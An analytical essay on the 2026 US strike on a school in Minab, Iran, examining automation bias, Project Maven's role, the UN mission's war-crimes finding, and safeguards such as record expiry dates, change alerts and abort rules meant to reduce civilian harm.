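Psychologists have tested automation bias many times. In the best-known study with a military theme, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. If that pattern holds for soldiers, a large group of recent users with brief training would be worrying. But the participants were members of the public, and their answers had no consequences for anyone's life or career.

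*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments with more than 500 people in total. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, judged whether one of them was an enemy, and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

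Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group averaged 73%, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The sample is small and the setting is medical, but the participants were qualified, were working in their own field, and had recently been warned about AI's faults.

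None of these experiments involved an out-of-date record. The participants had other evidence, such as an image or a patient's history, and many still followed bad advice. A reviewer at Central Command who saw only the database entry would have had nothing to check it against, so even a very sceptical reviewer could have approved the target. The experiments make it plausible that some staff relied too much on Maven, but they can't show that this was why the school stayed on the list.

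Some policy writers make stronger claims than this. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) states that human oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and names automation bias and short decision times among the reasons. Experiments with students, survey panels or doctors could not establish that. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns more cautiously that commanders "may become too willing to defer to algorithmic recommendations", as quoted in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*.

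### Three reviewers and one record

The usual answer to worries about deference to AI is that no target depends on a single person, since intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all see each one. How much this helps depends on whether they look at different evidence.

Suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of the errors in a target list, and that they work independently. An error gets past three of them only if all three miss it:

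0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that half the time all three simply trust the same old record. In those cases every error in the record gets through. In the other half they check independently, as before:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.504, or about 50%

Adding people hardly changes the result.

| Reviewers | Errors missed if all check independently | Errors missed if all trust the same record half the time |
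|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 4% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 50.02% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because trusting the record also makes each reviewer miss more errors, as the row for one reviewer shows. Suppose instead that each reviewer still misses only 20% of errors, but that three-quarters of those misses happen because all three trusted the same record. Then 15% of errors get past all three, about 19 times as many as with independent checks. A manager who measured each reviewer separately would find a 20% miss rate in both cases and not see the difference.

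Adding someone who starts from other evidence does help. If a fourth person looks only at a recent photograph and a map of local schools, without opening the record, and also misses 20% of errors, the 50% falls to about 10%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often American reviewers trust the label. But the calculation fits what happened at Minab and in Belgrade, where many people approved a target and few had a separate way to know what the building was.

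The arithmetic is the same whether the shared record is on a computer screen or in a paper folder, which gives some support to the officials who say AI was incidental. Software can still make the problem worse if it shows everyone the same entry in the same form, but it can also help if it shows the recent photograph next to the entry.

### Too many targets to check

Other critics are more concerned with how many targets Maven let staff handle than with whether staff trusted it. They argue that if software can assemble more than 1,000 targets for one day, a person's approval of each one becomes a formality.

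The Pentagon agrees about the pace but treats it as an achievement. Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee in May that the department had four times as many users and eight times the daily AI data consumption, and had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region. Stanley credited tools that "amplify human judgment". President Trump told Time in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America.

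On 16 September, witnesses testified before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises their testimony as a warning that human approval may not ensure real control over decisions that AI has shaped. The witnesses listed on the commission's hearing page include Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. The list leans towards human rights groups and academics, and includes nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir.

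The president's and the witnesses' accounts could both be true, because a person can make every lethal decision without being able to check the facts behind it. Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the person has the time, evidence and authority to say no, and Trump's assurance covers none of these.

There is reason to doubt that haste fully explains the error. Reviewers who passed over the Minab building between 2019 and the war also missed it, although they were not preparing 1,000 strikes for the next morning. Checking was impossible only at the pace the administration had demanded, so a shortage of time helps explain the error but does not necessarily excuse it.

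It is also hard to learn anything from Maven's involvement alone. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, it supported the strikes that went well as well as the one on the school, and there are almost no strikes without Maven to compare them with. Hudson proposes a compulsory pause and independent audit after grave civilian harm, which would make sense whatever caused the error.

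### Somalia before and after Maven

One way around this difficulty is to examine a war that American forces fought first without Maven and then with it. Namir Shabibi tried this in *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study for Airwars that The Intercept published at the same time. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that month with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

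| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from a higher rate per strike.

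The higher rate could be partly chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear in at least a quarter of comparisons even if the underlying risk had not changed. The growth in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, but it has another obvious explanation.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that air strikes rose sharply after the directive, and ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, dates the escalation from July 2017. Shabibi's article also mentions that the administration let officers lower in the chain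 of command approve strikes, and that the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths without AI.

The dates also weaken the comparison. The rules changed in March 2017, so the "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules. Comparing the two periods doesn't cleanly measure the effect of either the rules or Maven.

It is also uncertain whether the later strikes used Maven much. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and according to Manson, special forces in Somalia disconnected the early algorithms because they found them useless. If the software was off for part of the two years, it could hardly have caused the deaths that occurred while it was off. Somalia was familiar terrain for the early models, because developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. In unfamiliar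 terrain, the models reportedly detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%.

Airwars' counts are also minimums. *Back Again* (2023), an earlier study based on the same records, explains that the counts combine news reports, military statements, the findings of other monitors, answers to freedom of information requests, and Somali posts on Twitter. This is a sensible way to count deaths in places that investigators can't easily reach. But if journalists paid more attention to Somalia as the bombing grew, they would have found a larger share of the deaths, and that alone would have made the rate seem to rise.

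Shabibi concedes much of this, and writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". The Intercept headlined the article *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, but its main conclusion is more modest, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, though they could not rule out a small benefit outweighed by the effect of the looser rules. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published answer contains no figures.

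One case in the article links Maven to civilian deaths more directly than the totals do. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was focused on his compound in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat was in the vehicle, on his way home from work with two friends. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. By this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then mistook it for a threat. Without the detection there might have been no attack, so the AI may have contributed to the deaths without making an error.

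Barisha also shows how much the Somalia data differs from the Minab case. Early Maven drew attention to moving objects in live video, whereas the Minab school was a fixed site in a database. If Maven did increase harm in Somalia, it probably did so by giving commanders more targets. That would support critics' concern about the number of targets, but it would be little evidence of whether staff in 2026 expected Maven to detect an out-of-date label.

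### The UN mission's finding

Many lawyers consider the choice of tool less important than the duty to verify a target, which Article 57 and customary law place on the people who plan and decide on an attack. On this view, a breach is the same whether officers trusted a program, a colleague or a printed list. Human Rights Watch told the UN Human Rights Council in March that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. Orenstein (2026) argued in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict requires a serious effort to learn from the strike and prevent the next failure.

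The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran went furthest. In a report released on 17 September 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack on the school, and that this was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that day on a sports centre in Lamerd. Central Command had said in March that it did not attack the city. The mission's findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

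*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says the mission considered the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no sign of military use. According to the mission, the United States had not updated its intelligence or confirmed that the building was a military objective. The Los Angeles Times quotes the mission's conclusion that this "went beyond negligence". The mission held that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and was reckless about that risk.

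Reuters later corrected its account of the intelligence behind the strike. The corrected story, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026), refers to the site's proximity to a Revolutionary Guard naval complex and omits an earlier statement about an Iranian commander. Copies of the uncorrected version are still online.

The ICTY committee distinguished between negligence and recklessness in 2000, and the difference depends on what people knew. A planner who attacks knowing that a record may well be wrong is reckless, while one who never suspects that it is old is careless at worst. CNN reported that the databases had flagged Iranian records as out of date and that senior commanders went ahead regardless. If true, this would be important evidence of recklessness.

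Even then, it is hard to say whether a commander who approves many targets at once knew of a "substantial risk". Suppose that a commander approves 100 records that are each ten years old, and that sites change use at 1% a year. The chance that any particular building has changed is about 9.5%, so the commander perhaps did not know of a substantial risk to that building. But the chance that at least one of the 100 has changed is more than 99.99%, so a mistake somewhere on the list was almost certain, although not every changed site becomes a school. The legal test is usually applied to each attack separately, which suits a commander who approves targets one at a time better than one who approves them by the hundred.

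The mission's label "indiscriminate" raises another problem. In Additional Protocol I, the word mainly describes attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective, or that use weapons that cannot be aimed at one. The missiles at Minab were precise and hit the building on the list. The label is easier to defend if firing at a building without finding out what it is counts as not aiming at a military objective. Otherwise, the case looks more like a mistaken attack on a civilian object.

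Several lawyers found the report's reasoning too thin. Two days after its release, the law blog Opinio Juris published *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The mission's evidence was also limited. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that it had drawn on interviews with 73 witnesses, 75 documents from the Iranian government, satellite images, photographs, video and expert information (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). Those sources covered the whole report, much of which concerns Iran's killing of protesters. The mission had no access to Iran, and Hossain listed no American documents, which are the best evidence of what American officers knew.

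The United States is partly responsible for that. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. After the mission's report came out, the Defense Department declined to comment. A senior administration official told the Los Angeles Times that "The United States does not target civilians", and President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. Both statements deny intent, which the mission did not allege. It accused the United States of recklessness, which does not require intent.

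The legal argument can proceed without settling what Maven did, but it is less useful for deciding what to fix. A duty that rests on a whole institution can also leave no individual accountable. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the strike violated humanitarian law and leaves American accountability to a second article.

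### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Analysts may have neglected the record, staff may have assumed that Maven would catch old records, and commanders may have left too little time for anyone to find out that it didn't. These would also be institutional failures, since the Pentagon decides how many analysts it employs, what it tells users about their software and how many targets it strikes in a day. Palantir's statement that finding bad intelligence was not its job is consistent with all of these explanations.

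Two disagreements remain. Albergotti's sources treat Maven as incidental, while the officials in the inquiry think reliance on it contributed. Some people say real checking was impossible, while others say commanders could have checked and chose not to.

Maven's logs from February would do most to settle the dispute over the software. They should show who opened the Minab entry, for how long, and whether the screen displayed the age of the building's label. They might also show whether the databases' warnings about old records reached Maven. If a reviewer saw a warning and approved the target anyway, it would be hard to blame the software. If Maven dropped the warning, Palantir's claim that there is no evidence of a fault would need to be re-examined. The contract, the training material and any messages between Palantir's staff in Tampa and Central Command would show whether anyone had led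 users to expect an automatic check.

The dispute over whether reviewers had enough time depends on different documents, mainly the order that set the size of the first day's attack, the vetting record for the school, and any advice to postpone strikes on fixed sites. A written warning that analysts could not check the list in time, and a record that a commander decided to proceed anyway, would support the mission's finding of recklessness far better than anything now public. Haste would be a much weaker explanation if the documents showed that every reviewer had a fair amount of time and still accepted the label.

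The Pentagon's unpublished report may quote some of this material, but a summary that only lists "overreliance on AI" among the causes would not answer the main questions. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) urge legislators to ask defence officials how they use AI in targeting and what protects civilians when they do. Inspectors general with the access that the three senators requested could read the logs themselves.

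## Freshness checks, change alerts and aborting a strike

Staff can catch an out-of-date record or an unexpected arrival before a commander approves the target, between approval and the weapon's release, or while the weapon is in flight. Slow changes, such as the conversion of a barracks to another use, are easiest to catch early, when staff may have weeks to investigate. Nobody can predict who will walk into a courtyard two minutes before impact, so only a check in the final minutes can protect those people.

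### Dates that force a review

The easiest safeguard is to put a date next to each fact in a target folder, showing when somebody last established it. The label "naval facility" on the Minab building's entry would have carried a date about ten years old, even if a reviewer had opened the entry the year before. For this to work, analysts have to record which facts they checked, and programs that merge records have to keep the original dates.

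People can ignore the date on a record. CNN's sources said that the databases flagged old Iranian records before the war and that commanders went ahead. An expiry date is a stronger safeguard because, once it passes, the software keeps the target off the approved list until somebody reviews it.

How long a record should last depends on how fast places change. If sites change use at a rate of λ per year, and a commander will accept a chance p that a record is wrong, the oldest acceptable record has an age of

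t = −ln(1 − p) ÷ λ

If 1% of sites change each year, a commander who accepts a 1% chance of error can use records up to a year old. In a fast-changing city where 5% of sites change each year, the limit is about 73 days. If the commander accepts an error in only one record in 1,000, the limit at the 1% rate is about five weeks.

Short limits require a lot of staff time. Reviewing 10,000 records once a year, at half an hour each, takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time analysts. Reviewing them every five weeks takes about 30 analysts. Half an hour is optimistic, since the American effort to update several thousand North Korean targets took more than a year. Letting most records expire and renewing only those that planners want to use would take less time. Renewing a list of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 50 people could do in a ten-hour day.

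A rule against striking targets whose records have expired is weakest in a crisis, when hundreds of records may be out of date and a commander may want to waive the rule for all of them at once. A better rule would require a separate waiver for each target, with a reason and the name of the person who approved it. Before the Iran war, this might have produced hundreds of hasty signatures. But planners would also have seen how many fixed sites nobody had checked, and could more easily have left some of them for the second week.

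### Comparing the record with other sources

A review does little good if the reviewer sees only the old entry. The analyst's 2019 remark about the Minab site was in a tool with no link to the target database, and there are other gaps like this. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, which the Los Angeles Times quotes, acknowledges that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems involved. It tells staff not to rely on local databases.

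A link between the systems would have needed to attach the remark to the building's target entry and put the entry on hold until someone with the authority to edit it had resolved the conflict. Making the remark searchable would not have been enough, because reviewers with 1,000 targets to approve do not search for remarks they have no reason to expect. Some remarks will be mistaken, and an unnecessary hold takes up some of an analyst's time, but that seems acceptable for a fixed site in peacetime.

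Some targeting experts also hope for an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps, which would pass any anomaly to a person. At Minab, the public information existed, but the check would still have needed a map that marked the school in roughly the right place and a rule for civilian sites inside or beside a military compound. Staff would have to download the map data in bulk, because looking up 1,000 coordinates on a public website could reveal the target list. An enemy could add a false school to a public map, so a match should lead to a review and not remove the target automatically.

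Public maps would be especially useful for the no-strike list, which otherwise repeats errors in the target database. Humanitarian notification, in which aid organisations send armed forces the coordinates of their sites, is another source independent of the database. For it to work, the organisations must trust the recipients and update their lists, and the coordinates must reach whoever is about to fire, which did not happen at Kunduz. Notification would probably not have protected the Minab school. It mainly covers hospitals, warehouses and shelters that aid organisations run, and a local school in a country not yet at war has little reason to send its address to a foreign military.

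### Maven's new functions and the Agent Network

The functions Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike, which recheck the intelligence behind each target, belong at this stage. The evidence that they work is thin. One unnamed person told the Los Angeles Times that they had caught anomalies, but did not say how many, or whether any involved a protected building rather than a mistyped coordinate. There are also no public figures for how many bad records the functions miss or how many good ones they flag. Their value depends heavily on whether they can check sources beyond the official entry. At Minab they would have needed the 2019 remark, a recent satellite image or the school's website.

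The Pentagon announced a second effort, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that its chief AI office leads the project with Pacific Command, Southern Command and others. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, describes AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, though people would still make the decision.

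The Los Angeles Times links the project to the idea of automatic checks against public maps. Agents that scan continuously could run such checks long before a war. But the project's announced purpose was to shorten the time between finding intelligence and acting on it. An agent that turns an old entry into a strike option within seconds would make the problem worse. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight but had no results to report at the launch. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

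Faster targeting also makes any human check look slower. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in written testimony that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks, and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A half-hour review of each target would have taken more than 6,500 hours. Commanders will find it hard to defend a half-hour step when every other step takes seconds, unless a rule requires it.

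### When a record only looks fresh

A serious objection to all these measures is that a recent date can make people trust a record too much. A reviewer may look at a building for ten seconds, see that it is still standing and renew the entry, so that everyone who opens the folder afterwards sees a recent date.

The effect is easy to estimate. A seven-year-old record has a 6.8% chance of being wrong if sites change use at 1% a year. Suppose that a reviewer would notice a change of use half the time, and reports no change. The chance that the record is wrong is then

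(0.068 × 0.5) ÷ (0.068 × 0.5 + 0.932) = 3.5%

The review has roughly halved the risk. The new date makes the risk look much lower than that, because a record that was really a week old would have about a 0.02% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer checked only that the building still stood, the risk is still 6.8%.

So a folder should show what the reviewer checked and the evidence used, such as "recent image, entrances and yard examined, no sign of civilian use". This takes longer than ticking a box, and some reviewers will paste in the same sentence every time. Supervisors could discourage that with spot checks, slipping a few known schools coded as military sites into a batch of records and counting how many the reviewers find.

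The same objection applies to Maven's new functions. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence even before it could. That expectation is more reasonable now that it can, but staff may also be more likely to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound.

### Four alerts between approval and release

A target that was sound when approved can change before the strike. Lewis and Ilachinski propose four AI functions to catch such changes, as well as mistakes that people have missed. All four warn a person, who makes the decision.

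One function monitors the area around a target and sends an alert when people or vehicles enter it. It uses object recognition of the kind that Project Maven developed. A camera has to cover enough ground to show people approaching, even after the operator has zoomed in on the target, so a second camera may be necessary. The function can't detect a family that is already indoors.

Another check compares the images behind the collateral damage estimate with the latest ones. A busy operator could easily miss a few extra cars outside a building, which may mean that visitors have arrived. For this to work, staff have to keep the original images with the target file, and the new images have to show the site from a similar angle. Shadows, snow and cars that come and go every day would cause false alarms.

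The swapped-vehicle function checks whether the car on the screen is still the one that analysts identified. It could help when a drone loses sight of a car under a bridge and starts following a similar one on the other side. It would not have helped in Kabul, where the drones followed the same white Corolla all day and the mistake was about its driver.

The last function looks for protected symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent, and alerts the operator or the chain of command. Lewis and Ilachinski treat a symbol as a reason to check, because a site can lose its protection and an enemy can misuse a symbol. An old or damaged symbol may also be unreadable. No account mentions such a symbol at the Minab school, so a detector would probably have found nothing there.

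Symbol recognition is the only one of the four for which Lewis and Ilachinski mention a field test. They report in a footnote that field experiments by Australian forces showed it was useful, but they give no accuracy figures or test conditions. They base their case for the other three on how past strikes have harmed civilians and on similar technology in other uses. They also apply their ideas to the Kabul strike, and suggest that an alert about people near the car could have triggered an automatic pause. This reconstruction is reasonable, but it is not a test, because they already knew what the software would have had to find.

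They wrote in 2022 that they did not see armed forces seeking equipment because it could protect civilians. Shabibi's later study of Somalia found no evidence that early military AI had reduced harm there. Neither finding is evidence against the four functions, because nobody has shown that American forces in Somalia used anything like them.

### Reviewing the alerts

An alert is only useful if someone has time to look at it. Suppose that a list of 1,000 targets includes five sites that have changed use. A change detector catches 90% of changed sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

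real alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts = 995 × 0.05 ≈ 49.8

Reviewers receive about 54 alerts, of which four or five are real. Checking them all at half an hour each takes about 27 hours of work. Ten people could finish in under three hours, but Central Command's one-person civilian-harm team would have needed nearly three ten-hour days.

This approach is still far better than giving every target a half-hour review, which would take 500 hours. It leaves about one changed site undetected for every two lists of this size. Running the detector on every target would also improve on the usual practice that Albergotti describes, in which reviewers ask for a computer comparison only if they notice something odd. Under that practice, the software never examines the sites where reviewers noticed nothing, which is where it could help most.

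The 90% figure may be too high. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. Finding a change between two images is a different task, so that figure does not apply directly, but at 60% the detector would catch three of the five sites and the reviewers' workload would hardly fall. Whatever its accuracy, the detector would also miss any site that changed before its baseline image.

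Reviewers who see eleven false alerts for every real one may also start to dismiss alerts. If they wrongly dismiss one real alert in five, they catch 3.6 changed sites instead of 4.5. Staff could make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alerts, but it would then miss more schools. They could also sort the alerts so that reviewers see a new playground before a new shed.

### Stopping a weapon in flight

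Until release, a crew can abort simply by not firing. After that, it depends on the weapon.

| Weapon | How to divert it after release | Last chance to abort |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell or unguided bomb | None | Before firing or release |
| Satellite-guided bomb with fixed coordinates | Usually none | Before release |
| Laser-guided bomb or missile | The operator moves the laser spot to a safer place | Seconds before impact |
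| Cruise missile with a data link | Controllers send a new target or route | Often minutes before impact, because the order has to pass through a headquarters |
| Loitering munition, a drone that circles and then dives on a target | The operator calls off the dive | Seconds before impact, if the link works |

An operator can abort a strike only if the reason to abort appears well before impact, because noticing, deciding and steering all take time. Suppose a weapon must land at least 200 metres from its original aimpoint and can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. It moves ½ × 10 × t² metres sideways in t seconds, so it needs about 6.3 seconds to move 200 metres. If the operator takes three seconds to notice a child, three more to decide and one to send the command, the child must be visible about 13 seconds before impact. For a missile that flies for 30 seconds, that means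 within the first 17 seconds of flight. If the operator must also telephone a headquarters for permission, there may be no time to abort.

To abort a strike after release, the operator also needs somewhere to send the weapon. Crews can choose an empty field or a stretch of river before they fire, so they don't have to search for one in the last seconds. A crowded neighbourhood may have no such place, which is a reason for stricter checks before release.

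The people with the best view of a target often don't control the weapon. An analyst in another country may see a bus approaching, while the pilot sees only the aimpoint and the commander sees neither. An abort procedure needs an open channel between them and a short phrase that everyone understands, such as "abort, abort". CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user orders a strike and then monitors its effects through surveillance feeds. The same feeds could be used for a last check before impact, if someone is assigned to watch for civilians and can reach whoever controls the weapon.

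None of this works if the link to the weapon fails. An enemy may jam it, a satellite connection may drop, or a hill may block the signal. The analyst can then see the bus and call for an abort, but the weapon never receives the command. Engineers can add a second channel, but someone still has to decide in advance what the weapon should do when it receives no signal.

### Strike unless stopped, or hold unless reconfirmed

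Under a "strike unless stopped" rule, an approved attack goes ahead unless someone calls it off. Under "hold unless reconfirmed", it goes ahead only if someone checks the target again and confirms the strike. The two rules give different results only when nobody makes the final check or the communications link is down, in which case the attack goes ahead under the first rule but not under the second.

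This example uses the same 1,000 targets with five changed sites. We assume that a final check, when it happens, reveals a changed site 80% of the time and never rejects a valid target.

| Final checks completed | Changed sites hit under "strike unless stopped" | Changed sites hit under "hold unless reconfirmed" | Valid strikes held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.9 | About 100 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 0.5 | About 498 |
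| 10% | 4.6 | 0.1 | About 896 |

The hold rule prevents more wrongful strikes when checks are rare, but it also delays more valid ones. In every row, it delays about 199 valid strikes for each wrongful strike it prevents, because the list has about 199 valid targets for each changed site. With seven-year-old records, of which 6.8% may be wrong, it delays about 14 valid strikes for each wrongful one it prevents. The hold rule therefore makes the most sense for old records.

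The consequences of holding a strike depend on the target. A naval headquarters will probably still be there tomorrow, so the strike is delayed by a day. A missile launcher may drive off or fire in that time. Lewis and Ilachinski accept that some situations need immediate force, such as self-defence or an important target that is about to escape. An enemy who learns that a lost link cancels a strike also has a strong reason to jam links. Commanders can avoid some of this risk by requiring the reconfirmation before launch, when it travels over their own networks rather than a link to the weapon.

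Speed has military value because the side that makes decisions faster has an advantage. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, explains this through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the American colonel John Boyd's term for the cycle in which commanders make decisions. But Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that the present approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". The argument for speed applies mainly to an enemy who is reacting, not to a building. A country that chooses when to start a war can also reconfirm its opening-day targets the day before.

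A sensible compromise would hold attacks on fixed sites until someone reconfirms the target, and allow attacks on launchers in the open unless someone objects. Commanders would need to write down who decides which rule applies, or staff under pressure may label every target urgent.

American doctrine may be moving towards a default of "strike unless stopped". Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the April 2026 revision describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitors has to notice a problem and step in to prevent a strike. The doctrine recognises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical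 operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

### Time and area limits on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that these weapons will complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If a weapon cannot do this, for example because conditions have changed, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

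The 2023 revision added the area limit. Scharre (2023) compared the two versions and notes that the earlier text limited only time, while the new one allows for other environmental and operational limits as well. The Pentagon also changed the surrounding requirement from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls softer. The new wording is arguably more honest, since no test can ensure how a weapon will behave in war, but it gives critics a weaker standard to hold the Pentagon to.

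A time limit, if short enough, reduces the risk that the scene changes between the operator's last look and the strike. If civilians arrive at a place twice an hour on average, and a loitering munition may attack at any time in the next 30 minutes, there is up to a 63% chance that someone has arrived since the operator last looked. A ten-minute limit lowers that maximum to 28%. The directive doesn't set a number of minutes, so the protection depends on what the commander intends.

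The time and location limits do almost nothing about slow change. A missile can comply with both and still hit the wrong building, if it arrives on time at the intended coordinates. The directive also covers weapons, so it doesn't set rules for how software such as Maven recommends a target to a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones, and urges the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

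The January 2023 text may change. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that orders the Pentagon to update its policy. The following month, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating definitions that nobody can agree on. A revision could add a limit on the age of target information. The limit could prevent a weapon from launching against a fixed site if nobody had confirmed the site's use within, say, 30 days.

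### Making it normal to stop

A crew can have a clear view, a working link and a weapon they can divert, and still go ahead with a strike because nobody feels entitled to stop it. Restraint is more dependable as a procedure, with conditions for aborting that staff write down before the mission, than as a matter of character, which is how armed forces often treat it.

The conditions for aborting a strike should be things an observer can see or measure. "Abort if the risk to civilians is too high" leaves a sensor operator to make a legal judgement in seconds. An operator can more easily act on "abort if anyone enters the yard", "abort if we lose sight of the car for more than ten seconds" or "hold if the number of people exceeds the estimate". Such rules will sometimes stop a lawful strike, since the law permits some attacks that would harm civilians. A commander could allow for this by pausing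 the strike when a condition is met and then deciding whether to resume. The April 2026 doctrine is a step towards such rules. The Los Angeles Times reports that it says a command should issue guidance on reducing civilian harm and consider criteria for positively identifying a target.

Who has the authority to pause a strike matters as much as the criteria for pausing it. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target in 1999 had no agreed way to put it on hold. A rule could let anyone who is watching a target or working on its file pause the strike, but let only the commander resume it. Some factories similarly let any worker stop the production line. The risk is that nervous staff will pause too often. Commanders can measure how often this happens, and if pauses do little harm and are often justified, they can accept a fair number of them.

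People also have to believe that a pause won't damage their careers. This is difficult in an organisation that counts targets, which is how an anonymous source described the Israeli target centre. A unit could treat unnecessary pauses as routine, and record every pause and what it revealed. Those records would also show which alerts are useful. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis argue in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* that armed forces can manage risks to civilians better if they collect data on harm and use it in training, planning and equipment decisions. A strike stopped in time causes no casualties, so it will be missing from that data unless someone records it.

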